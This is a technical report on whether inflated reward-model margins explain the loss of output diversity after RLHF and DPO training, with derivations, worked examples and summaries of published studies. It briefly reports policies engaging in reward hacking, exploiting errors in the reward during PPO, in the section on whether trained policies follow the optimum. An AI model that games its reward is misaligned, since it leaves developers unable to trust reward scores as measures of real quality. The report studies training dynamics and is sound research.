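# Do inflated reward margins explain the loss of output diversity in aligned language models?

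## Background: measured diversity and the policy that preference rewards define

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant partly by training it on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the kind of answer they chose more likely. The resulting "aligned" models give less varied answers than the models they started from. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) includes two stories that one such model wrote about a doctor and a close family member, both about a Dr. Amelia caring for her father.

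One possible explanation for the loss of diversity involves the reward, the number that preference training assigns to each answer. The reward margin is the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. If 80% of the relevant people prefer answer A to answer B, a margin of about 1.39 matches that preference, for reasons given below. A larger margin is inflated. It overstates how much better A is, and training then concentrates too much probability on A. This report examines how much of the measured loss of diversity comes from inflated margins.

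The right fix depends on what causes the loss of diversity. If inflated margins cause it, developers should calibrate or cap the rewards and can leave the rest of training alone. If accurate rewards would reduce diversity just as much, calibration won't help, and it makes more sense to add a separate term to the training objective that favours spread-out probability, as Slocum and colleagues propose. If the diversity is lost before training uses any reward, neither fix would prevent the loss.

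Narrowing a model's outputs can misrepresent people's views or remove errors. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on reducing income inequality in which four policies draw 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. A model that names the first policy 99% of the time misrepresents the public. But Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that if half of all people hold a misconception, nobody wants a model that repeats it in half of its answers.

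### From base model to aligned model

In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. The result is the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model to imitate example responses written by people or other models.

Preference training starts from the SFT model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, the SFT model produces pairs of answers and human labelers pick one from each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns from those choices to give any response to a prompt a single numerical score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its samples score highly. Researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. A frozen copy of the SFT model serves as the reference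 policy, and training penalizes the policy for departing from it.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling loop. Many developers now add another reinforcement-learning stage with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer or piece of code is correct.

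Comparing a base model with an aligned one measures the combined effect of several training stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that diversity fell most steeply at different stages in different versions of the open Olmo 3 models. Preference training seems to reduce diversity too, since earlier work found RLHF models less diverse than SFT models (cited in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026).

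### Measures of diversity

Most of the evidence concerns per-prompt diversity, which is how much responses sampled for the same prompt differ from each other. Researchers measure it in at least five ways, and the measures do not always agree.

Policy entropy is the average negative log-probability of a model's own samples. A model that gives two answers with equal probability has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. If it gives one of them 99% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.06. Because there are too many possible long responses to enumerate, papers usually report token entropy instead, which is the average uncertainty over the next token. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports token entropies of 0.281, 0.184 and 0.024 for three checkpoints with progressively more SFT, the last of which put almost all its probability on a single next token.

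The other four measures need only a set of sampled answers. Distinct n-grams count different words, or different short runs of words, and divide by the total. That penalizes long texts, which repeat words more often. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed the expectation-adjusted version, EAD, in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022). It divides the number of distinct items U by the number that a uniform random draw of the same length T from a vocabulary of size V would yield on average:

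EAD = U / ( V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T) )

With a toy vocabulary of 10 words, a 10-word text with 4 distinct words has a plain score of 0.40 and an EAD of 0.61, while a 20-word text with 5 distinct words has a plain score of 0.25 and an EAD of 0.57. The correction is much weaker with a real tokenizer. For sixteen answers of 200 tokens each and a vocabulary of 100,000, the expected number of distinct tokens is 3,149 out of 3,200, so EAD and the plain score nearly coincide. Comparisons between models with different answer lengths therefore still need a separate check for length. Karouzos and colleagues did this check and found that length did not explain their ordering.

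Mean pairwise embedding distance measures how much answers differ in meaning. It is often labelled SBERT, after the family of sentence encoders it uses. The encoder turns each answer into a vector, and the score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs. For example, if two of three answers are paraphrases with similarity 1 and the third has similarity 0.4 to each, the average similarity is 0.6 and the diversity is 0.4.

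NLI diversity measures whether answers agree logically. Stasaski and Hearst introduced the idea in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022), using a classifier to judge whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues take the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, average it over both orders and all pairs, and subtract the result from 1. "The hotel is cheap" and "the hotel costs little" would score near 0, two unrelated remarks about the hotel would score near 1, and "the hotel is cheap" and "the hotel is expensive" would score close to 2. A high score can therefore reflect either a real range of views or inconsistency.

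The Vendi score estimates how many different answers a sample effectively contains. Friedman and Dieng (2022) define it in *The Vendi Score* as exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between all n answers, after the table is divided by n. These eigenvalues sum to 1. Four answers that form two pairs of duplicates, with no similarity between the pairs, give eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 and a score of 2.

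The Vendi score distinguishes high levels of variety more clearly than average distance does. If a large sample is split evenly among completely dissimilar kinds of answer, going from two kinds to four to eight raises the average distance from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles each time. But the Vendi score's quality depends on its similarity function. Karouzos and colleagues compute it from the same SBERT similarities they use for average distance, so agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

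### Why token entropy and variety of meaning can move apart

A model can have higher token entropy than another but less variety in substance. Suppose a model writes 200-token answers in which the first token picks one of two different solutions with equal probability and determines all the tokens that follow. Its entropy averages 0.0035 nats per token. A second model always gives the same solution but chooses between two synonyms with equal probability at every position. Its entropy is 0.69 nats per token, 200 times higher, although its answers differ only in wording.

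Real models show milder versions of this. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained models to find paths through graphs in which different routes ran through different concepts. They compared GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt, with a version that added a bonus for diverse routes. The bonus clearly widened the range of routes, but token entropy did not distinguish the two methods. On science questions, self-distillation, where a copy of the model that has seen a correct solution guides training, had higher token entropy than GRPO but gained less from repeated attempts. With Qwen3-8B as the starting model, self-distillation averaged 72.7% on one attempt and 78.7% when one correct answer in sixteen attempts was enough, while GRPO averaged 71.9% and 83.6%.

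SFT can also raise one measure of diversity while lowering another. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), fine-tuned models had more plausible continuations at each token than the base model, but their answers were less diverse. On a creative-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues saw EAD rise and SBERT diversity fall.

The theory of preference training concerns the probabilities of whole responses and does not specify which responses mean the same thing. An intervention that raises token entropy may have restored variety only in wording.

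### How preferences become rewards

The standard bridge from human choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the probability of preferring response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x is the logistic function σ of the reward margin:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

The margin equals the log-odds of the preference. If 80% of people choose y₁, the odds are 4 to 1 and the accurate margin is ln 4, or 1.39. A margin of 3 would imply 95% agreement, so a reward model that assigned it would have an inflated margin. Training fits the reward model by minimizing −log σ(margin) over the labelled pairs, where the margin is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's.

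Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the margins unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Doubling all rewards, however, doubles every margin and raises a predicted preference rate of 80% to 94%. In principle, researchers can therefore detect inflation by comparing the margins with the rates at which people choose each response. To do this they need a preference rate for each pair, which a single label does not provide.

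### The policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty

The reinforcement-learning stage maximizes average reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy π_ref. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own samples. For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average over y from π of: r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

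The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty, and smaller values let the policy depart further from the reference model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to preserve diversity and to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate.

This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define a new distribution

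π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives log π_ref + r/β = log π_opt + log Z(x). Substituting this into the quantity to minimize leaves

KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x)

Only the first term depends on π. It is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt. The analytic optimum, π_opt, is therefore the unique best policy. It is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β).

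Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. It cancels when one divides the probabilities of two responses, which leaves the formula on which most of the later argument depends:

log( π_opt(y₁)/π_opt(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β

The log-probability ratio of two responses is their reference log-ratio plus the reward margin divided by β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) work through the implications in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely. If their rewards are equal, their probability ratio is the same as under the reference policy for any β.

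Between those extremes, the two terms compete. In one of Slocum and colleagues' toy problems, a common response has reward 0.75 and reference log-probability −4.05, while a rarer one has reward 1.0 and reference log-probability −5.95. The optimum gives them equal probability at β ≈ 0.13, favoring the common response at higher values and the rarer one at lower values. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β in RLHF and DPO at 0.01 to 0.1.

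DPO targets the same optimum but first solves the formula for the reward, which gives r = β · log(π_opt/π_ref) + β · log Z(x). When this reward is substituted into the Bradley-Terry model, the Z terms cancel, leaving a preference probability that depends only on the policy and the reference. DPO therefore treats β · log(π/π_ref) as an implicit reward and minimizes −log σ of the implicit margin between the chosen and the rejected response. If the fit to people's preferences is exact, the policy's log-ratio for a pair is again the reference log-ratio plus the log-odds of the preference divided by β.

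### Reward scale and penalty strength are interchangeable

Suppose a faulty reward model multiplies every reward by a constant c. The exponent in the analytic optimum becomes c · r/β, which equals r/(β/c). Dividing β by c would therefore give the same policy.

In a simple example, only two responses are possible, both are equally likely under the reference policy, and 80% of people prefer the first.

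| Margin | β | Margin/β | Probability of the preferred response | Policy entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 (accurate) | 1 | 1.39 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 2.77 (doubled) | 1 | 2.77 | 94% | 0.22 |
| 1.39 (accurate) | 0.5 | 2.77 | 94% | 0.22 |
| 2.77 (doubled) | 2 | 1.39 | 80% | 0.50 |

The second and third rows describe the same narrowed policy. One has an inflated margin, and the other has an accurate margin with a weaker penalty. Nobody could tell from the optimal policy's outputs which of the two produced it.

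The ambiguity is worse in DPO because there is no separate reward model to inspect. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) distinguishes the KL coefficient from the scale of noise in the annotators' choices. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two, so preference data cannot determine either one until the units of reward are fixed by convention.

According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), practitioners often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. If all rewards double in such a run and the adjustment works perfectly, β also doubles, and the final policy is the same as it would have been without the doubling (last row of the table). Uniformly inflated margins could not explain a loss of diversity in that case.

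The equivalence holds only if the inflation is uniform. If a reward model doubles the margins on some pairs and gets the others right, no single change of β reproduces the result. Uneven inflation is therefore the part of the hypothesis that differs from a weak penalty in theory.

### Why the question needs interventions

Comparing a finished model's rewards with human preference rates can show that the margins are inflated, but not that the inflation reduced diversity. To test whether it did, researchers have to retrain with a margin control and keep the other stages fixed. A margin control is any change that limits, rescales or calibrates the margins, or alters how strongly the policy responds to them.

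Shrinking all rewards by a common factor gives the same optimal policy as raising β. If diversity then recovers, the ratio of margin to β was too large for diversity, but the margins may still have been correct. Shrinking only the margins that exceed people's log-odds would test for inflation directly.

The formula also assumes a perfect optimizer. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) cautions that practical algorithms, including the widely used PPO and GRPO, optimize stand-ins that only approximate the objective above. An experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that this gap matters in practice. It tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current one during training. In theory, k rounds of this at a given β have the same optimum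 as one round at β/k. In the experiment, both methods did about equally well on the learned reward, but resets achieved significantly higher true reward. Since two methods with the same optimum produced different models, the equivalence of reward scale and β is a prediction that also needs testing in trained models.

Inflated margins have five rivals, and more than one can be at work in the same model:

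- Accurate rewards may already be enough, because a small β magnifies even a correctly measured preference into near-certainty.
- The SFT data may have narrowed the model before preference training began, for instance because the example responses came from only one or two other models.
- Reinforcement learning may miss the analytic optimum, since it learns from a limited number of its own samples and can stop producing good responses that it rarely tries.
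- DPO may cause likelihood displacement, in which the preferred responses themselves lose probability during training and other outputs gain it.
- Sampling settings such as a low temperature, which favours the likeliest tokens when the model generates text, may account for part of the measured loss without any change in the model's weights.

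## The case that inflated reward margins cause the loss

Inflated reward margins explain the loss of diversity only if three things are true. First, reward-model training must produce margins larger than the log-odds of people's preferences. Second, the analytic optimum must turn that excess into a larger imbalance in probability, which it always does because it is exponential in the reward. Third, real training must bring the policy close enough to the optimum for the imbalance to appear in its samples. The first condition has a clear mathematical basis, but measurements of it are few and their results are mixed.

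### Why fitted margins grow too large

Let m be the reward margin between the two responses in a pair. If every label for the pair favors the same response, the Bradley-Terry training loss is −log σ(m), and its derivative is

d/dm [ −log σ(m) ] = −σ(−m) = −1 / (1 + exp(m))

The derivative of the training loss with respect to the margin m is negative for every m. It approaches zero quickly, from −0.27 at a margin of 1 to −0.05 at 3 and −0.007 at 5, but a larger margin always lowers the loss further, so no finite margin minimizes it.

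Disagreement among the labels keeps the margin from growing indefinitely. If a share p of the labels favors the first response, the derivative of the loss becomes σ(m) − p, which is zero at the accurate margin, m = ln(p/(1 − p)). The formula therefore gives the right margin when the labels reflect how much people disagree, and an inflated one when they show too little disagreement. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, credits Azar and colleagues with describing the extreme case, in which all annotators agree. The margin implied by the data is then infinite, and DPO keeps pushing the policy's log-ratio upward to match it.

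Small panels of raters often agree by chance. If 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, five raters will all choose A in 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of such pairs, and three raters will in 51%. With only one rater, the data can't show any disagreement.

A neural network tends to score similar responses similarly, so opposite labels on similar pairs limit its margins. This effect weakens when the network has enough capacity to memorize individual pairs.

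Majority voting inflates reward margins even with unlimited data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard practice reduces split votes to a single majority label. If five raters are drawn from a population that prefers one answer to another 80/20, most of the five will choose the popular answer 94.2% of the time. A reward model that fits those labels perfectly will learn a margin of 2.79, about double the 1.39 that matches the 80/20 split.

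Data cleaning can remove still more of the disagreement. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators to compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3. They averaged the three most similar judgments, then dropped pairs where those three were more than two points apart (10% of tasks) or where the average rounded to zero (22% of samples). Weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. They did this to keep noise out of the reward model, which is reasonable, but some of the discarded disagreement was probably real, and none of it could limit the reward margins once it was removed.

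### Early stopping, weight decay and label smoothing

Developers limit the growth of margins in several ways, usually to prevent overfitting in general.

Early stopping can prevent the worst inflation because the margin grows more and more slowly. In an idealized case where gradient descent acts directly on the margin of a one-way pair, starting from zero, the margin m after training time t satisfies m + exp(m) = 1 + t. It takes 4.4 units of time to reach 1.39, 17.8 units to reach 2.77 and about 260 to reach 5.55. However, developers often choose the stopping point on held-out data. If majority votes also produced the held-out labels, the model that matches the majority votes scores best. In the example above, that model would predict 94% rather than 80%.

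Weight decay penalizes the squared weights of a model. In a reward model whose last layer is linear, doubling that layer's weights doubles every margin, so weight decay gives the margins a finite optimum. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses weight decay for one of its designs. For another, it adds a penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in a pair. This keeps rewards centered on zero but does not limit margins, because rewards of +5 and −5 sum to zero and incur no penalty.

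Label smoothing assumes that each label has a small probability ε of being wrong. For a pair whose labels all agree, the fitted margin is then ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.20 for ε = 0.1. This cap is the same for every pair, regardless of how divided people actually are. If people split 55/45 but the few available labels all agree, the fitted margin is still 2.20, while the accurate margin is 0.20. If the labels reflect an 80/20 split, smoothing lowers the fitted margin to 1.05, below the accurate margin of 1.39.

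None of these methods uses the actual preference rate. Each can leave some margins too large and make others too small.

### Training losses that set the margin

The regular Bradley-Terry loss uses only which response was preferred, not how strongly. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticizes it for treating all pairs alike, however much the responses differ in quality. Wang and colleagues compared the regular loss with two alternatives that also use the strength of the preference, s, which is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. The margin loss, which they took from earlier work, subtracts s from the reward margin inside the logistic function. Their own scaled loss multiplies the regular loss by s.

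The third and fourth columns below give the margin that minimizes each loss when 80% of labels favor one response and every label has the same strength. The last column gives the accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, after training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data with each loss.

| Loss | Formula | Best margin, s = 1 | Best margin, s = 3 | RewardBench |
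|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | −log σ(m) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 91.5% |
| Margin | −log σ(m − s) | 2.15 | 4.10 | 91.5% |
| Scaled | −s · log σ(m) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 92.7% |

The margin loss itself inflates reward margins. Strong ratings may go with wider agreement, so a larger margin on those pairs could be accurate, but the values 1, 2 and 3 are not based on log-odds. The scaled loss does not change the optimal margin if both sides feel equally strongly. But if the 80% say "much better" and the 20% say "slightly better", the optimal margin rises to 2.48. On pairs where every label favors the same response, the scaled loss has no finite optimum either, and the margin grows faster because each update is larger.

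RewardBench accuracy cannot detect inflated margins because it counts only how often the better response gets the higher reward. Doubling every reward would double the margins but leave all three scores unchanged. A developer who chooses a training loss by this benchmark therefore cannot tell from the scores whether the loss inflates margins.

### Measured calibration

A reward model is calibrated if, among all pairs for which it predicts 80% agreement, 80% of the labels agree with it. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort pairs into bins by predicted probability, take the absolute gap between the average prediction and the observed rate of agreement in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size.

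Fang and colleagues provide the most useful comparison for the inflation hypothesis. They trained Llama models on the same response pairs with either "soft" labels, which gave the share of votes for each response, or "hard" labels, which gave only the majority choice. The hard labels produced larger margins. Fang and colleagues then measured the models' accuracy and cross-entropy on a separate benchmark, PPE-P. Cross-entropy is the average of −log of the probability that the model gave to the actual label. Predicting 50% for every pair would give a cross-entropy of 0.693.

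| Training data | Model size | Cross-entropy, soft labels | Cross-entropy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 8B | 0.663 | 0.911 | 60.4% / 59.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | 1B | 0.679 | 0.678 | 57.3% / 57.4% |
| HelpSteer3 | 1B | 0.883 | 1.002 | 59.0% / 59.0% |
| PersonalLLM | 1B | 0.759 | 1.232 | 57.5% / 58.5% |

The hard-label model trained on MultiPref picked the right response 60% of the time, but its probabilities had a higher cross-entropy than a constant 50%, which scores 0.693. Its margins must have been too large for this benchmark. If all margins are multiplied by a common factor, cross-entropy is a convex function of that factor and equals 0.693 when the factor is zero. Because the model's cross-entropy is above 0.693 at a factor of 1, it must be lowest at some factor below 1.

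This is good evidence that inflation occurs and that majority labels can make it worse, but the outcome depends heavily on the data. Soft and hard labels gave nearly identical results on HelpSteer2, and soft labels did not prevent inflation on HelpSteer3 or PersonalLLM. The votes in PersonalLLM came from ten reward models, not people. The test pairs also came from a different source than the training pairs. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) warns that calibration on one distribution of comparisons does not guarantee calibration on another, so some of these models may have been better calibrated on their own data. Reinforcement learning creates a similar shift, though, because the policy's answers drift away from the ones people compared.

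*RewardUQ* gives the main evidence against widespread inflation. Its reward models, based on Qwen3 models of various sizes, mostly had calibration errors below 0.10 on RewardBench. Smaller models were only slightly overconfident on the pairs where their predictions were most certain. But the paper selected only among training settings with a calibration error of at most 0.05 on validation data, and it trained each model for a single pass over its data. These results suggest that developers can avoid large calibration errors when they check for them, but don't show that they usually do.

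Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, examined existing reward models on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate too, but the correlation was imperfect and was weakest for mathematics and precise instruction-following. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of miscalibration on language-model training to future work.

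Few studies test for inflated margins in this report's sense, which requires comparing a reward model's margins with the share of people who prefer each response. RewardBench records only which response is better, and in many of its pairs one response is correct and the other is wrong. Nearly everyone might prefer the correct response, so a large margin on these pairs can be accurate. A reward model that is well calibrated on them may still inflate its margins when people are closely divided, as they might be between two good poems.

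Averaging can also hide inflated margins. Suppose a reward model predicts 80% agreement for two equally large groups of pairs, and the true rates are 65% in one group and 95% in the other. Its calibration error is zero because the true rates average 80%. But in the first group it assigns a margin of 1.39 where 0.62 would be accurate.

### From an inflated margin to a narrower policy

In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with an 80/20 preference and β = 1, doubling the margin cut the optimal policy's entropy from 0.50 to 0.22 nats. The ratio between the two probabilities is exponential in the margin, so doubling the margin squares the ratio, from 4:1 to 16:1. The less popular response, which one person in five prefers, then appears in about one sample in 17. Tripling the margin would reduce that to one in 65.

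Majority voting among five raters almost exactly doubles the 80/20 margin. This ordinary labelling practice could therefore more than halve the entropy in this example, even when the two answers are ranked correctly.

The example depends on β = 1. At β = 0.1, even the accurate margin gives the preferred response nearly all the probability, and the main rival explanation starts from this result.

### Uniform and uneven inflation

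A larger β can cancel uniform inflation, and the inflation from majority voting is nearly uniform. With five raters, voting multiplies the accurate margin by about 1.9 for a 60/40 split, 2.0 for 80/20 and 2.2 for 90/10. Doubling β would therefore cancel most of its effect.

There is some evidence that a simple correction can calibrate a reward model's score differences well. *WildReward* (2026) used a two-parameter logistic curve to convert its model's score differences to probabilities. The researchers fitted the curve on half of the RM-Bench Normal benchmark, and the calibration error on the other half was below 3%. However, they trained the model by ordinal regression instead of with the Bradley-Terry loss, and a low average error doesn't rule out large errors on particular pairs.

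Chance agreement among raters inflates margins less evenly. Of two pairs with the same 80/20 preference, one may receive five identical labels and the other a four-to-one split. The first pair then has no finite best-fitting margin, but the second pair's is accurate, so no single β can correct both.

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C equal probability, and accurate rewards would make A twice as likely as B and B twice as likely as C at β = 1. Suppose also that the reward model doubles the margin between A and B but has the correct margin between B and C.

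| Rewards | β | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% | 0.96 |
| A–B margin doubled | 1 | 73% | 18% | 9% | 0.76 |
| A–B margin doubled | 2 | 54% | 27% | 19% | 1.00 |

Doubling β restores the ratio between A and B, but it makes C too likely. Entropy ends up slightly too high, so a researcher who measured only diversity would see a complete recovery and miss the distorted preferences.

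Reward models can also share a bias toward some feature of the answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to identical answers. The reward models consistently favored the version with higher confidence, even when the benchmark marked the answer as worse. Raising β would weaken this bias, but it would also weaken every legitimate preference.

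Rho argues that DPO has a similar problem, since a single β cannot suit pairs with very different margins. His method reduces the training signal separately for each pair with a large estimated margin. This is more precise than using a single β, but it shrinks large margins whether or not they are accurate.

### Whether trained policies follow the optimum

The strongest evidence that a trained model can reach a calculated optimum comes from a small, controlled setting. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the outcome of a simulated robot push. The push had 12 possible outcomes, whose frequencies were known. They then continued training the model on comparisons between outcomes, using a loss equivalent to DPO at β = 1 with a constant reference.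 In each comparison, a judge preferred the outcome closer to what had happened.

Before this second stage, Shi and colleagues calculated the distribution that would minimize the expected loss. It predicted the model's final distribution, including which outcomes gained probability. Their forecast of the effect of a single update was much less accurate, barely better than a guess of no change.

However, training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred under the given conditions, and the model did not become narrower. This happened because an impossible outcome can still be closer to the truth than the outcome it is compared with. The experiment therefore supports the claim that policies follow the optimum, at least with 12 outcomes and training to a plateau, but it does not show that inflated margins reduce diversity in open-ended text.

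Results from Fang and colleagues hint that large reward margins cause problems in reinforcement learning. Their soft-label and hard-label reward models performed about equally well in best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards matters. In PPO, where the size of the margins also matters, the hard-label rewards quickly led to worse answers, as judged by a separate reward model. Larger margins could explain the contrast, but answers deteriorated in the same way with a reward model of a different design, which also estimated its own uncertainty. Fang and colleagues attribute both failures to reward hacking, meaning that the policy exploited errors in the reward. They report only the quality of the answers, not their diversity.

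Leng and colleagues studied how one reward model bias affected the policy. On a set of commonsense questions, SFT models stated a wide range of confidence levels, while versions trained with PPO or DPO mostly stated high ones. When the researchers corrected this bias before running PPO, the policy's stated confidence matched its accuracy better than after PPO with the original reward model and the same prompts. The bias thus seems to have narrowed one feature of the answers, their stated confidence. The correction also changed which answers the reward model preferred, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of margin size.

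### What the explanation predicts

If inflated reward margins cause the loss of diversity, shrinking them without changing how the reward model ranks any pair of responses should restore the variety of the policy's answers. The reward model's benchmark accuracy would stay the same, because it depends only on those rankings.

Correcting the margins should also restore only part of the lost diversity. In the two-response example, accurate margins raise entropy from 0.22 to 0.50 nats, but the reference policy starts at 0.69. Inflation cannot account for the remaining 0.19 nats, because a policy that matches an 80/20 preference has to be less varied than an even split. If shrinking the margins returns diversity to the reference level, it has removed real preferences along with the inflation.

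If inflated margins cause the loss, diversity should also fall most on prompts where the reward model most exaggerates agreement, such as questions that divide people but on which the few raters happened to agree. A small β would instead reduce diversity most where people really do agree. Testing this would require many more raters per pair than the three to five in HelpSteer2-Preference.

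## The case that accurate rewards already produce the loss

A policy can lose nearly all its variety even if the reward model has no inflated margins. The analytic optimum divides every margin by β, and developers usually set β well below 1, so a correctly measured preference can become a near-certainty. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that under common settings this happens with any training algorithm, because a narrow policy maximizes the objective that developers chose.

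### Preferences to the power 1/β

Slocum and colleagues express the argument as a proposition about two responses. If a share p of people prefer response y to response y′, the optimal policy gives y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

The same formula applies to y′, with 1 − p in place of p. The proof has two steps. First, a reward model with enough labels minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss by predicting the true preference share:

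p = exp(r(y)) / ( exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)) )

The denominator is the same for both responses, so each response's exp(r) is proportional to the share of people who prefer it. The analytic optimum multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β), which is exp(r) to the power 1/β. Substituting the preference share for exp(r) gives the proposition.

Every margin in this proof is accurate. If both responses are equally likely under the reference policy, then at β = 1 the policy gives each response as often as people prefer it. But in Slocum and colleagues' usual range for β, 0.01 to 0.1, the formula raises the shares to a power between 10 and 100. In the 80/20 example, at β = 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1, and the policy gives the popular response 99.9999% of the time. At β = 0.01, the odds are about 10⁶⁰ to 1.

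The result extends to more than two responses if a single set of rewards can describe all the preferences. In the imagined survey on income inequality, the most popular answer had 55% support, but with equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives that answer 99.996% of the time.

*RLVF* (2024), a paper on training with written feedback, includes a small demonstration with a reward model that learned the ideal reward perfectly. The feedback was a request to shift from one distribution of answers to another. The optimal policy matched the requested distribution at β = 1, but at smaller values it overshot, exaggerating the differences between the original and requested distributions.

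Developers can't simply set β to 1, because β also controls how strongly the reference policy influences the result. Suppose the reference policy favors one answer by 99 to 1, but 80% of people prefer the other. At β = 1, the optimal policy still gives the unpopular answer 96% of the time. At β = 0.1, it gives the popular one 99.99% of the time. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which uses separate coefficients for output diversity and the influence of the reference policy.

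*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examined such imbalances using Llama-2-7B. The reference model often gave one response in a pair a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences on the same pairs were milder. Any extreme imbalance in the optimal policy at β = 1 would therefore come mainly from the reference model. This does not necessarily mean the reference model is narrow, because two long texts can easily differ in probability by a factor of thousands when a model has a vast number of texts to choose from.

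Developers can use a smaller β to reach a higher average reward. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) proves that the analytic optimum also solves the problem of finding the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the reference among all policies that reach a given average reward. A higher average reward therefore requires a larger departure from the reference policy, even with perfect rewards. Neither this problem nor the original one requires the policy to cover all the acceptable answers.

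### When a larger margin still matters

If accurate margins already produce near-certainty, inflated margins have little diversity left to remove. In the 80/20 example at β = 0.1, doubling the margin changes the odds from about a million to one to about a trillion to one. Both policies would give the same answer in practically any sample of realistic size. Majority voting among five raters roughly doubles this margin, so replacing the majority labels with the full vote shares would correct the reward model but make no measurable difference to the policy.

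The preferred response's share of the probability depends on the reward margin divided by β. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, a ratio above 5 gives the preferred response more than 99%. A 62/38 preference is enough to pass 99% at β = 0.1, and a 51/49 preference is nearly enough at β = 0.01.

The table shows how doubling the margin at β = 0.1 affects two responses that start out equally likely, with an entropy of 0.69. The last column gives the share of the total entropy loss that comes from the doubling.

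| Preference | Probability, accurate margin | Probability, doubled margin | Entropy, accurate | Entropy, doubled | Share of loss from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52/48 | 69% | 83% | 0.62 | 0.45 | 69% |
| 55/45 | 88% | 98.2% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 45% |
| 60/40 | 98.3% | 99.97% | 0.09 | 0.003 | 12% |
| 80/20 | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.01% |

When preferences are clear and β is typical, the accurate reward already accounts for nearly all of the loss of diversity. Inflated margins can therefore explain much of the loss only where people are almost evenly divided or β is larger than usual.

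### Small differences and equal rewards

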